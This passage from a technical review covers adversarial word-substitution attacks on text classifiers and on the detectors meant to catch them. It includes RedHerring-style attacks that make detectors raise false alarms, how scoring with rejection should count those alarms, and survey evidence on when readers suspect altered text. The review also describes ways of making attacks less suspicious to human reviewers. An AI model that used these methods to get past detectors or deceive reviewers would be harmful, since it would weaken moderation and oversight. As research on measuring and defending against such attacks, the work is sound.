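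1. It averages the numbers that the classifier's last layer produces for each piece of the text. This gives a single embedding, e(X), for the whole text.
2. It ranks the words by importance. In the best-performing version, a word is important if a tiny change to its own embedding would strongly affect the classifier's prediction.
3. It masks each of the 20 most important words in turn and calculates a new embedding, e(X₋ₖ), where k is the masked word.
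4. It passes the movements and the importance scores, in the order of the words, to a small neural network trained to recognise attacks.

The movement for word k is

sₖ = 1 − cos(e(X), e(X₋ₖ)).

If masking the word leaves the embedding's direction unchanged, the cosine is 1 and sₖ is 0.

Across three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers, the average movement was about 1.9 times as large for attacked texts as for untouched ones. With the best ranking method, it was 0.028 against 0.014. The ratio was still 1.88 when Tuck and Verma masked words at random, and most words picked at random from a long text would be ones the attacker had left alone. So the averages suggest that the whole text becomes less stable, not just the replaced words, although Tuck and Verma write that attacked words are disproportionately sensitive to masking.

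The choice of words affected detection accuracy, which averaged 88.5% with the best ranking and 77.5% with random words across the 18 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. Tuck and Verma summarise their results as over 85% accuracy, but five of the 18 combinations fell below that, the lowest at 75.5%. All five involved BERT-Attack, which, like BAE, uses a language model to choose replacements that suit the context. The highest accuracy, 96.8%, was for DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words.

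GPS also detected BERT-Attack less well after training on a different attack. Trained on DeepWordBug, it had an F1 score of 0.943 on that attack but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. A detector that flags every text scores 0.667 if half of the test texts are attacks. Training on TextFooler, which replaces whole words, raised the BERT-Attack score to 0.839. Changing the classifier lowered the score less, from 0.886 to 0.827, when Tuck and Verma trained GPS on RoBERTa and tested it on DeBERTa, a later model of the same family.

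Short texts are likely to cause false alarms in GPS because each word makes up more of the average, so masking one moves it further. False alarms are also likely when a text has one unusual word that changes how the classifier interprets the others. Like UAPAD, GPS needs access to the inside of the classifier. It also needs examples of attacks to train on.

### Hiding the words that look out of place: RTD-Guard

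RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026, combines the two approaches. It first looks for odd words and then checks whether they affect the classifier. To find them, it uses ELECTRA, a language model whose developers trained it to spot words that another model had swapped into a sentence. (RTD stands for replaced token detection.) RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious words or pieces of words, runs the classifier on the masked text, Xᵐ, and raises an alarm if

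(p_y(X) − p_y(Xᵐ))² > 0.09,

which means a change of more than 0.3 in confidence.

In one example, an attack on a news item about email fraud turned "fraud squad chief" into "hoax battalion leiter". The classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news, with a confidence of 0.54. After RTD-Guard masked the suspicious words, the classifier gave science and technology a confidence of 0.96. That left at most 0.04 for world news, so the squared difference between the world news confidences before and after masking was at least 0.25.

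Zhu and colleagues explain why it matters which words a detector masks. GradMask, an earlier detector, masks the words that most influence the classifier's label. In an attacked text, these tend to be the attacker's replacements, but in an ordinary text they are the words that carry the meaning, such as the adjectives in a review. Masking several of them can destroy an ordinary text's meaning, and GradMask's false alarms rose sharply as it masked more words. The oddest words in an ordinary text are usually names, rare terms and connecting words, which seldom decide the label, so masking them does less harm.

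That should protect RTD-Guard from many of the false alarms that names cause in FGWS. But it could still wrongly flag a text whose oddest word also determines its label, such as a review whose only criticism is an invented insult. RTD-Guard also needs a version of ELECTRA trained in the language of the text.

Zhu and colleagues compared the detectors on a BERT classifier, with each one set to flag 10% of untouched texts. RTD-Guard caught about 98% of PWWS attacks on news items, film reviews and restaurant reviews, while WDR caught 92% to 95% and FGWS caught 88% to 91%. Against BAE, which does not particularly favor rare words, FGWS caught only 62% to 65%, while RTD-Guard still caught at least 98%. RTD-Guard checked 2,444 news items in 35 seconds, while WDR took 384 seconds because it has to run the classifier once for every word.

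### Accuracy and false alarms in Rusert's tests

Before trying his own attack, Rusert tested WDR, FGWS and UAPAD on sets of texts, half untouched and half altered by PWWS, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. An appendix gives each detector's accuracy on untouched texts alone, and subtracting that from 100% gives its false positive rate. The table shows the range across three classifiers for each dataset. AG News contains short news items in four categories, and the other three datasets are film reviews.

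| Dataset (average words per text) | WDR: accuracy | WDR: false positives | FGWS: accuracy | FGWS: false positives | UAPAD: accuracy | UAPAD: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (43) | 92.3–94.0% | 10.7–14.5% | 88.7–91.5% | 11.9–20.0% | 90.8–94.1% | 9.6–14.7% |
| IMDB (215) | 80.3–88.2% | 9.4–19.6% | 82.2–90.5% | 7.9–13.5% | 70.0–77.0% | 12.6–30.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (21) | 55.5–77.1% | 23.3–45.2% | 81.8–83.7% | 9.2–23.6% | 78.8–81.1% | 16.8–31.3% |
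| SST-2 (20) | 64.0–80.8% | 25.7–43.0% | 63.0–82.3% | 8.9–51.3% | 69.4–83.1% | 15.8–43.0% |

The detectors did best on news items. WDR did worst on short reviews, as Mosca and colleagues had found. Its worst result was 55.5% accuracy, with ALBERT on Rotten Tomatoes. It flagged 45.2% of untouched reviews and, judging from the two accuracy figures, about 56% of attacked ones. An alarm from this pair was therefore very weak evidence that somebody had altered a review. The same pair produced the false alarm on the "more fresh" review, so that example shows an attack on a detector that was already close to guessing.

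The classifier can matter as much as the detector. On Rotten Tomatoes, FGWS flagged 23.6% of untouched reviews with ALBERT but 9.2% with RoBERTa. The highest rate in the table, 51.3%, comes from FGWS with DistilBERT on SST-2. The labels from that copy of DistilBERT were little better than guesses, so its confidences were a poor basis for any detector. Without it, the highest rate for FGWS on SST-2 would be 16.3%.

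With RoBERTa, Rusert reports false positive rates for FGWS of 7.9% on IMDB and 8.9% on SST-2, slightly lower than those of Mozes and colleagues. The rates are much higher with some other classifiers, which suggests that a threshold of 0.05 works better for RoBERTa than for those classifiers.

Tuck and Verma report the accuracy of the main version of GPS but not its false positive rate. The extended version of the paper, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), gives precision and recall on AG News for a variant that ranks words differently. If half the test texts were attacks, these figures imply that the variant flagged 19% to 27% of the unaltered texts. The main version was more accurate on the same task (89% against 80% to 82%), so its false positive rate was probably lower.

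Even the better results would give a reviewer many false alarms. On AG News with ALBERT, FGWS flagged 18.1% of untouched items and about 98% of attacked ones. The imaginary site gets 1,000 ordinary posts and 100 attacks a day. At FGWS's rates, about 65% of its reviewer's queue would be false alarms, even if nobody tried to cause them. Attacks are probably rarer than this on most sites, which would make the share of false alarms higher.

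Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more attacks. When Mozes and colleagues limited FGWS to false positive rates of 1% and 5%, it caught between 34% and 90% of attacks on long reviews, depending on the attack and the limit, and between 32% and 67% on short ones. Mosca and colleagues lowered WDR's threshold, which increased the share of attacks it caught on long reviews from 95.2% to 98.4% and its false positive rate from 10.5% to 17.7%. They suggest such a setting for cases where a missed attack would be disastrous and false alarms would do little harm.

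## Whether an alarm on altered but correctly classified text is an error

One of the reviews in Rusert's experiments says that the film *Stuart Little 2* "manages sweetness largely without stickiness". His attack changed the end of that phrase to "without any stickiness". ALBERT correctly labelled the new version positive, with a confidence of 0.91, and WDR reported an attack, with a confidence of 0.52. WDR's alarm was correct if an alarm means that an attacker altered the text, but wrong if it means that an alteration misled the classifier.

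The two meanings require different evidence. A person can tell whether the classifier was wrong by reading the text and its label. They would need the text's history to know whether an attacker altered it, because an honest critic could have written "largely without any stickiness". WDR gives the same output for identical texts, so it would have flagged the critic's review too, and that alarm would be a mistake under both meanings.

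### How Rusert counts the alarms

Rusert defines a detector as a program that labels a text as modified by an adversarial attack or not. By that definition, the alarm on the *Stuart Little 2* review is correct. Yet in scoring his experiments, he writes that the altered texts "should all be labeled as non-attacked" and counts every alarm on them as a false positive. He reasons that a reviewer would see a correct label and so no sign of an attack. He also describes detectors as looking for changes meant "to subvert a classifier". That description fits his scoring better than the definition does, since the attacker here is trying to subvert the detector rather than the classifier.

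A detector's score can depend heavily on whether these alarms count as errors. With ALBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, WDR's accuracy on the altered reviews was 6.0% if alarms counted as errors and 94.0% if they counted as correct detections of tampering. With the same classifier, WDR caught about 56% of ordinary PWWS attacks. The higher score doesn't show that WDR is a good tampering detector, because the attack chose its words for their effect on WDR.

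Rusert also lists false positive rates for the altered texts, but nearly all of them match the drop in the detector's accuracy. For WDR with ALBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, he gives 48.8%, which is the difference between the 94.0% of altered reviews that WDR flagged and the 45.2% of originals. This figure measures the extra alarms the attack caused, not the share of altered reviews that WDR flagged.

The instructions for his three human annotators mix the two meanings. The opening question is whether somebody modified the text "to trick the classifier to give the wrong label", and the closing question is whether it "has been modified by an attacker". For the *Stuart Little 2* review, the literal answer to the first is no and to the second is yes. An annotator who answered "no attack" might therefore have answered the opening question correctly rather than lost trust in the detector.

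### Failed attacks in other tests

Label-flipping attacks often fail, and a failed attack can leave an altered text that the classifier still labels correctly. Such texts are the closest thing in earlier research to false-alarm texts, but detector tests usually leave them out.

Tuck and Verma state that they tested GPS only on altered texts that had fooled the classifier. Mozes and colleagues calculate FGWS's true positive rate from "successful adversarial examples" and its false positive rate from untouched texts, so failed attempts count toward neither. In their tests, PWWS reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on long film reviews from about 93% to 41%, so roughly 44% of the attempts failed.

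Mosca and colleagues are less clear about how they treat failed attacks. They define an adversarial example as an altered text that changes the classifier's prediction, which would exclude failures. But they describe making one altered version of every original to train WDR, and don't mention what they did when the attack failed. Separating successful attacks from failed ones is older than these text detectors. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which presents a detector for images, reports detection rates for successful adversarial examples and treats failed ones as a separate category.

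In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) built a shared set of test data for text detectors. Their main tests also include only successful attacks, but they suggest that including failed attacks would be more realistic, since an attacker without access to the classifier will often fail. A version of TextFooler with stricter limits on changes in meaning failed in 95% of its attempts on news items.

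In a preliminary test, Yoo and colleagues included the failed attempts as attacks that a detector should flag, the opposite of Rusert's choice. Their own detector, which flags texts whose internal representation is unlike that of the classifier's training texts, did much worse on the subtler attacks. They caution that some failed attempts are nearly identical to the original text, so missing them may not be a serious fault. The result is also weak evidence about deliberate false alarms, because the words in a failed label-flipping attack were chosen to change the classifier's label, not to set off the detector.

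### Classifiers that can decline to answer

Theoretical work usually treats the classifier and detector as a single system, h, that can reject a text instead of labelling it. When the detector raises an alarm, h(X) = ⊥, which denotes a rejection. Otherwise, h(X) = f(X), the classifier's label.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, measures the errors of such a system by its "robust risk with detection". Let y be the true label of X, d a measure of distance between inputs, and ε the largest alteration allowed. The risk is the share of inputs X for which

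h(X) ≠ y, or h(X') ∉ {y, ⊥} for some X' with d(X, X') ≤ ε.

The system must label every untouched input correctly, so it can't score well by rejecting everything. It may reject any altered input without penalty. Suppose WDR raised no alarm on the original *Stuart Little 2* review. The combined system then labelled the original positive and rejected the altered version, which is a success under this definition.

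Even when rejecting an altered input doesn't count as an error, the standard is hard to meet. Tramèr proved that a system that meets it for alterations up to ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and withstands alterations up to ε/2. Given an altered input at most ε/2 from an original that the system handles correctly, the new classifier uses the system's label if there is one. If the system rejects the input, the classifier searches for an accepted input within ε/2 of it and uses that input's label. At least one exists, because the original is accepted and lies within that distance. Any accepted input found this way is at most ε from the original, so its label must be correct.

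The search is far too slow for practical use, but the proof gives a way to check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published image detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best then known. He thinks this is mainly because most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not ones adapted to the detector. To estimate a detector's risk, he often had to add up its false positive rate, the share of attacks it missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. The false positive rate covers only unaltered inputs, so a detector could score well even if an attacker could trigger it at will.

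*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case in a system called CCAT. It rejected only 1.8% of unaltered pictures of handwritten digits and, by Tramèr's measure, was robust on 75.5% of pictures against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. But for 99.3% of the test pictures, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel would make CCAT reject the picture, so an attacker could, in effect, cause a false alarm on almost any picture.

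They argue that rejections should have a cost. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, for example, a person may have to step in. Their "total robust loss" still gives a wrong label a loss of 1, but gives the rejection of an altered input a loss ℓ(r) that depends on its distance r from the original. They suggest two forms:

- **Step loss:** ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise, where α₀ is a chosen fraction between 0 and 1.
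- **Ramp loss:** ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, where a larger t makes the loss fall faster as the alteration grows.

The total robust loss is the average, over all originals, of the largest loss among each original's allowed alterations. Suppose distance is the number of added or replaced words and ε is four words. The altered *Stuart Little 2* review is one word from the original, so rejecting it has a ramp loss of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 when t = 1.

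In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a system that receives inputs one at a time, some ordinary and some inserted by an attacker. The inserted inputs can be anything, but the system learns their true labels afterwards. Its error is the number of wrong labels it gives plus the number of ordinary inputs it rejects. Rejecting an inserted input does not add to the error, although Goel and colleagues note that other versions could assign different penalties.

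The table applies these definitions to a review that the system labelled correctly before an attacker changed one word. The limit is again four words, and the true label stays the same. Each number is the loss from that one altered version. The last row shows Rusert's scoring, where 1 means a detector error.

| Scoring method | Alarm, classifier right | Alarm, classifier wrong | No alarm, classifier wrong |
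|---|---|---|---|
| Every rejection is an error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tramèr | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, step loss with α₀ = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, ramp loss with t = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Goel and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rusert | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only Rusert's scoring distinguishes a needless alarm from one that catches a mistake. In the others, a rejection replaces the classifier's label, so the score no longer depends on whether that label was right. On Rusert's hypothetical site, the reviewer sees both the label and the alarm. Scaling the penalty by distance doesn't solve this, because the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the classifier will mislabel the text. A one-word change can be harmless, as with "any", or can flip the label.

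Whether a detector should be allowed to reject text without penalty depends on what happens after a rejection. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that guesses which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If it declines to guess, it waits, as a processor without this feature would. Flagging a post, however, means someone has to review it, which nobody would have had to do without the detector.

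Blanchard and colleagues also give a guarantee that does not count such rejections as errors. If the system knows how ordinary inputs are distributed, their method should reject no more than two ordinary inputs on average, however many inputs arrive. Its number of wrong labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. But the guarantee does not limit how many inserted inputs the method may reject, and on a website each of those could be added to a reviewer's queue.

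### What the alarm is worth

The strongest reason to treat the alarm as correct is that it may reveal an attacker before an attack succeeds. A search like TextFooler's can take hundreds of queries for one long review, so an attacker who ran it on a live site would submit many altered texts that the classifier still labelled correctly. If the site linked the resulting alarms to an account, it could block that account.

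Yoo and colleagues give another reason. A company that uses a sentiment classifier to learn what its customers think may want to discard an attacker's review, even if the classifier labelled it correctly. This makes sense if the attacker invented the opinion, but if they only added a word to a real customer's review, discarding it loses a genuine opinion.

On the site that Rusert describes, though, the reviewer only decides whether each post may appear, and the *Stuart Little 2* review would have appeared without the alarm. The alarm took up the reviewer's time without changing the outcome. It might still be evidence of an attacker, but this reviewer has no use for that evidence.

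A false-alarm attack can make alarms better evidence that text was altered but worse evidence that the classifier was misled. Suppose the imaginary site gets 1,000 ordinary posts and 100 label-flipping attacks a day, and FGWS performs as it did with RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes. There it flagged 9.2% of untouched reviews and, judging from Rusert's accuracy figures, about 77% of label-flipping attacks. The site would then get about 169 alarms a day, and 77 of them (46%) would be for attacks that misled the classifier.

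Adding 100 false-alarm texts, of which FGWS would flag about 86, raises the total to 255 alarms. The share of alarms on altered texts rises to 64%, while the share on texts that misled the classifier falls to 30%. A security team looking for attackers might welcome the change, but a reviewer looking for wrong labels would find fewer of them per hour.

A detector may have to raise some of these alarms to catch real attacks. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues analysed a system that rejects every input near the classifier's decision boundary. Widening the rejected zone can help the system withstand larger alterations, but it also makes the system reject a larger number of slightly altered inputs. They proved that in the worst case no system can avoid this trade-off.

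### What a detector's documentation would need to say

"Error" has a definite meaning here only if the detector's documentation specifies whether an alarm indicates tampering or a misled classifier. If it indicates tampering, the documentation must also define tampering, since a spell-checker alters texts too. It should also cover unaltered texts that the classifier mislabels. Mozes and colleagues count an alarm on such a text as a false positive because nobody altered it, but a reviewer who corrects the label would find the alarm useful.

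The documentation should also give separate alarm rates for untouched texts, altered texts that keep the true label and altered texts that get a wrong one. For FGWS with RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, these are 9.2%, 86% and about 77%. The 86% comes from texts built to trigger the detector, and ordinary failed attacks would probably give a lower figure. A site could use these rates to work out the detector's error rate under either meaning of "error", but it would still have to estimate how many texts of each kind it receives and decide what a reviewer's time is worth.

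## What it means for a text to keep its meaning for readers

Studies of adversarial text judge the meaning condition by three different standards:

- Same label: readers give the altered text the label they would give the original. Validity is the share of altered texts that pass.
- Same meaning: readers think the altered text says the same thing as the original.
- No suspicion: readers who see only the altered text don't think a computer has changed it.

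A text can meet one standard and fail another. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a modern passage but can change its correct label. The table compares this edit with three real ones, the first from TextFooler and the other two from RedHerring. The verdicts on the real edits are judgments from reading them, not survey results.

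| Edit | Task | Same label? | Same meaning? | No suspicion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "why" → "wherefore" | Modern or Early Modern English | No | Yes | Depends on the passage |
| "Great character interaction" → "Gargantuan character interaction" | Positive or negative review | Yes | Roughly | No |
| "somewhat flawed" → "somewhat heavily flawed" | Positive or negative review | Yes | No | Probably |
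| A stray hyphen in the middle of a sentence | Positive or negative review | Yes | Yes | Probably, since people make typing mistakes |

The "flawed" review calls a film's treatment of a dreadful day in Irish history passionate "if somewhat flawed". After RedHerring added "heavily", ALBERT still narrowly labelled the review positive, and WDR flagged an attack with a confidence of 0.94. The complaint is now more serious, so the meaning has changed even if most readers would still call the review favourable. Rusert includes it among five examples meant to show that the attack preserves meaning for people, but it does so only by the standard that readers would give the review the same label. Even that is less certain than before, because some readers might now call the review negative.

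### Which standard a false-alarm attack needs

A false-alarm attack must keep the same label without making the reviewer suspicious. It doesn't strictly need to keep the same meaning, since the reviewer never sees the original and the attacker has no message to get across. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker usually does want to get a message across. For example, a threat that gets past a filter is useless to the sender if nobody can recognise it as a threat.

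Readers' suspicion of tampering matters more in a false-alarm attack than in a label-flipping attack. A label-flipping attack may succeed without anyone checking the text for tampering, but in a false-alarm attack a reviewer reads the text alongside an alarm, and will accept the alarm as correct if the wording looks tampered with.

Researchers usually ask survey participants whether a computer altered the text. A reviewer would also agree with the detector if a person seemed to have altered it by hand to get past the classifier. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected over 600,000 altered spellings people had used online, such as "demokRATs", and built an attack from them. They treat stealth as a separate requirement from meaning, and found that people judged whether a spelling looked natural by what they had seen in Reddit and YouTube comments. Computer-made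 misspellings often look unnatural by that standard. Of the variants the TextBugger attack produced for a list of offensive words, only 7% appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments, compared with 56% for the attack that used real spellings. But a reviewer could accept that a person had typed "demokRATs" and still think the alarm was reasonable.

Whether a text looks suspicious also depends on where it appears. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence could go unnoticed in a small child's homework but stand out in an academic paper. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives the example of a word from Shakespeare's English in an academic paper. An attacker therefore has more freedom on a film-review site than on a legal-advice site, because film critics often write oddly on purpose.

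### Whether readers may notice the changes

The idea that adversarial changes should be imperceptible comes from research on images, where changes to pixels can be too small for anyone to see. Changes to text are always visible, so researchers have had to decide what "imperceptible" should mean there. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the text looks almost the same, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls imperceptibility necessary, meaning that people shouldn't easily notice the changes.

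Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that adversarial changes to text often don't need to be imperceptible. Somebody posting abuse wants to get it past a filter and have readers understand it, and can do both even if readers notice the tampering. In one example, the attacker puts a space inside a swear word and adds "peace peace peace" at the end. Readers can still understand the message despite the obvious tampering. The synonym attack PWWS made the same message almost unintelligible by changing "place" to "topographic" and "toaster" to "wassailer".

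Chen, Gao and colleagues built an attack called ROCKET that misspells words, inserts spaces and stray characters, and adds distracting words at the beginning or end. Human annotators then scored how well several attacks preserved the harmful meaning, with 2 as the highest score. On toxic messages, ROCKET scored 1.98, PWWS 0.94 and BERT-Attack 0.35. On deceptive reviews, ROCKET scored 1.78, while DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, scored 2.00. Crude changes therefore preserved meaning better than the supposedly subtle ones. Chen, Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers who study real security threats should prioritize preserving meaning and using few queries over keeping changes small and wording fluent.

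They concede that fluency sometimes matters, since spam and fake news get a better response when they read naturally. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, put more weight on such cases. A phishing email with awkward vocabulary may get past the spam filter and still fail because the recipient doesn't believe it. They make the same point about a fake news story that an attack had filled with invented names such as "Donald Hobo".

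The two sides have different readers in mind. The target of an insult will understand it whether or not it shows signs of tampering. In an example from Morris and colleagues, people who download an illegal copy of a document may know that somebody has altered it and not care as long as they can read it. The attacker can ignore suspicion in both cases, but not in phishing, where the recipient has to trust the email.

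A false-alarm attack, like a phishing email, must not make its reader suspicious. The argument that changes to a text need not be imperceptible assumes an attacker who wants to deliver a message, but this attacker wants the reviewer to conclude that there was no attack. Adding "peace peace peace" to a harmless post might well trigger a detector, but the reviewer would see that the added words had triggered it.

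### What 378 readers made of nine attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 adults about the output of nine word-level attacks. The texts were reviews of up to 50 words from the IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp sentiment datasets. All the altered reviews had changed the label given by a DistilBERT classifier.

Each participant first read five altered and five original reviews, one at a time in random order, without seeing two versions of the same review. They labeled each one positive or negative, said whether it was grammatical, rated how clear its meaning was, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, they compared four other altered reviews with their originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

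People gave the right label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the originals. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the originals. The average rating for preserved meaning was 2.11, where 2 stood for "somehow".

In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people disagreed with the dataset's label on 28% of the altered reviews, but also on 11% of the untouched ones. The attacks therefore probably account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues overstate the attacks' effect by treating the full 28% as cases where the attack changed how people understood the text.

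The results varied widely between attacks:

| Attack | Readers gave the right label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
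| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Guessing between two labels would be right half the time, so BAE's 55.4% means its changes left readers with little idea of the original opinion. IGA's 87.5% is almost as good as the figure for untouched reviews, yet readers suspected IGA's reviews more often than BAE's. The Kuleshov attack nearly always kept the label, but readers suspected almost two-thirds of its reviews and gave it a middling score for preserved meaning. Across the nine attacks, the percentages for labels and suspicion are almost unrelated (correlation of about 0.1), so a researcher can infer very little about suspicion from validity alone.

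BAE and CLARE both use a language model to choose words that suit the context. That may explain why the reviews they produced drew less suspicion than most but lost the most meaning. A word can fit a sentence and still contradict the original, as "dull" would in place of "funny".

Clarity predicted suspicion much better. Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, close to the 21.43% for original reviews. Suspicion also rose with the share of words changed, while validity showed no such relationship. An attack that changes one word and leaves a clear sentence might therefore arouse little more suspicion than ordinary writing.

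Two figures reported by Dyrmishi and colleagues look odd and may be swapped. Readers reportedly suspected 73.0% of the altered reviews in which they saw no grammatical errors and only 44.6% of those in which they saw some. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors and may have been counted as the opposite. A mix-up would also explain why BERT-Attack had the fewest reported errors when people read its reviews alone and the most when they compared them with the originals.

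### Suspicion on a five-point scale

A yes-or-no question doesn't measure how sure readers are. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, asked people to rate sentences from 1, very confident that a person wrote it with no computer alteration, to 5, very confident that a computer altered it. They used about 3,000 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, a fifth of them original. The rest came from four attacks: TextFooler, BAE in its word-replacement mode, a synonym attack called Alzantot, and Pruthi, which adds typos.

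The average rating was 2.42 for altered sentences and 2.05 for originals, so readers leaned towards a human author in both cases. BAE had the highest average (2.68), followed by Pruthi (2.55), TextFooler (2.24) and Alzantot (2.23). The differences between the originals and both TextFooler and Alzantot fell just short of statistical significance.

Readers often disagreed about the same sentence. Three people each rated 315 of the sentences, and all three gave the same rating to only 43. For 23 sentences, one person chose 1 and another chose 5. Tonni and colleagues measure disagreement by how far ratings lie from the middle rating, which for three raters works out as

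(highest rating − lowest rating) / 3.

The result is 0 if all three raters agree and 1.33 if they disagree as much as possible. The average was 0.61. Three ratings drawn at random from all the ratings in the study would give about 0.70, so raters agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. Carelessness among the paid online raters probably wasn't the main reason, since three native English speakers who rated a smaller sample disagreed about as much (0.65).

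Examples from the earlier survey by Morris and colleagues, in which ten people judged each sentence, show why readers find it hard to tell whether a computer has altered a text. After TextFooler changed one review to describe a film as "restrained by its predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities", seven of the ten thought a computer had altered it, compared with one for the original. But when the attack changed "something really rather special" to "something really rather singular", only one person suspected either version. Unusual vocabulary can also make unaltered text look suspicious. For a review that mentioned a "tearjerker" and a "heavy irish brogue", five of the ten suspected the altered version and five suspected the original.

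Tonni and colleagues also compared suspicion with 11 automatic scores of how closely an altered sentence matches its original. The correlation was −0.06 for BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and −0.14 for the score most strongly related to suspicion. An attack that stays close to the original on these scores can therefore still look suspicious. Noisy ratings would weaken any correlation, but these weren't pure noise, because a program that Tonni and colleagues trained on the text and various other features predicted them with a correlation of 0.52.

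An attacker could use such a program too. Tonni and colleagues added a limit on predicted suspicion to TextFooler, then showed people its old and new versions of 23 sentences. For 18 of the sentences, people more often picked the new version as human-written. The test was small and used sentences chosen because the old versions looked especially bad, but it suggests that an attack can deliberately reduce suspicion.

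### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

Readers in the 2023 survey suspected most altered reviews, while readers in the 2025 survey thought most altered sentences were probably human. Part of the difference comes from the form of the question, because a reader with a slight doubt had to choose one side in 2023 but could give a rating of 2 in 2025.

Tonni and colleagues converted their ratings into yes-or-no answers. If only 4 and 5 count as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of altered sentences and 17% of originals. If everything above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. The second figure for altered sentences is closer to the earlier survey's 60%, but the figure for originals is nearly three times the earlier 21%. With either conversion, altered and original sentences differ by 10 percentage points, compared with 39 in the earlier survey, so the rating scale can't fully explain why the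 two surveys disagree.

The percentages from Dyrmishi and colleagues imply that readers would judge correctly about 69% of the time if half the texts were altered, and those from Tonni and colleagues imply 55% with either conversion. Guessing would give 50%. Morris and colleagues measured 69.2% directly, using an equal mix of original reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler.

Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts as evenly as they could across eight bands based on the share of words changed, up to 40%, so their sample may have contained more heavily altered reviews than the attacks normally produce. That would have raised suspicion. But the sampling doesn't explain the contrast with the 69.2% figure for TextFooler, which was also based on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. For TextFooler sentences from the same source, the ratings collected by Tonni and colleagues imply only 52%.

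How closely people read may matter more. Participants in the 2023 survey answered questions about sentiment, grammar and clarity before deciding whether a computer had altered the review. In the 2025 survey, people gave one rating per sentence and worked through batches of 53. Four-fifths of the sentences were altered, which may also have made strange wording seem normal. None of this explains why BAE looked more natural than TextFooler in the 2023 survey and less natural in the 2025 one, and Tonni and colleagues say they don't know the reason.

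In a smaller follow-up, Tonni and colleagues told people that most of the sentences were computer-altered. The average rating rose to 2.64 for altered sentences and 2.42 for originals, so untouched sentences now looked as suspicious as altered ones had in the main study. A reviewer's job resembles both surveys, because the reviewer has a long queue but also has an alarm as a reason to look closely. The alarm might make the reviewer more suspicious, as the warning did in the follow-up, and the attacker would then find it harder to convince the reviewer that the alarm was false.

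### Words added instead of replaced

Both surveys mainly tested replaced or misspelled words, while RedHerring adds words and leaves the existing ones in place. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that readers may perceive insertions differently. One of their nine attacks, CLARE, can insert or replace words, but its percentages don't separate the two. ROCKET also adds words, and its high scores suggest that additions needn't obscure a message. But it misspells words too, and the annotators scored only whether the harmful meaning survived, not whether the text looked altered. Rusert's three annotators saw both programs' outputs next to each text, so their answers don't show how suspicious the wording looks by itself.

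RedHerring probably preserves the label readers would give a text more often than the attacks in these surveys do. Reversing a review's meaning is an effective way to change a classifier's label, so label-flipping attacks tend to make such edits unless another check prevents them. RedHerring looks for words that leave the classifier's label unchanged, which should exclude many real reversals if the classifier is reasonably accurate.

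The same-meaning standard is harder for RedHerring to meet. In the five examples Rusert prints, it adds "any", "more", "heavily", "generally" and a hyphen. "More", "heavily" and "generally" change the strength of a claim. Like BAE, RedHerring uses a language model to find words that fit the surrounding sentence, so its texts may also read fairly naturally while drifting from what the writer said. That would suit a false-alarm attacker, who can accept some loss of meaning but needs to avoid suspicion.

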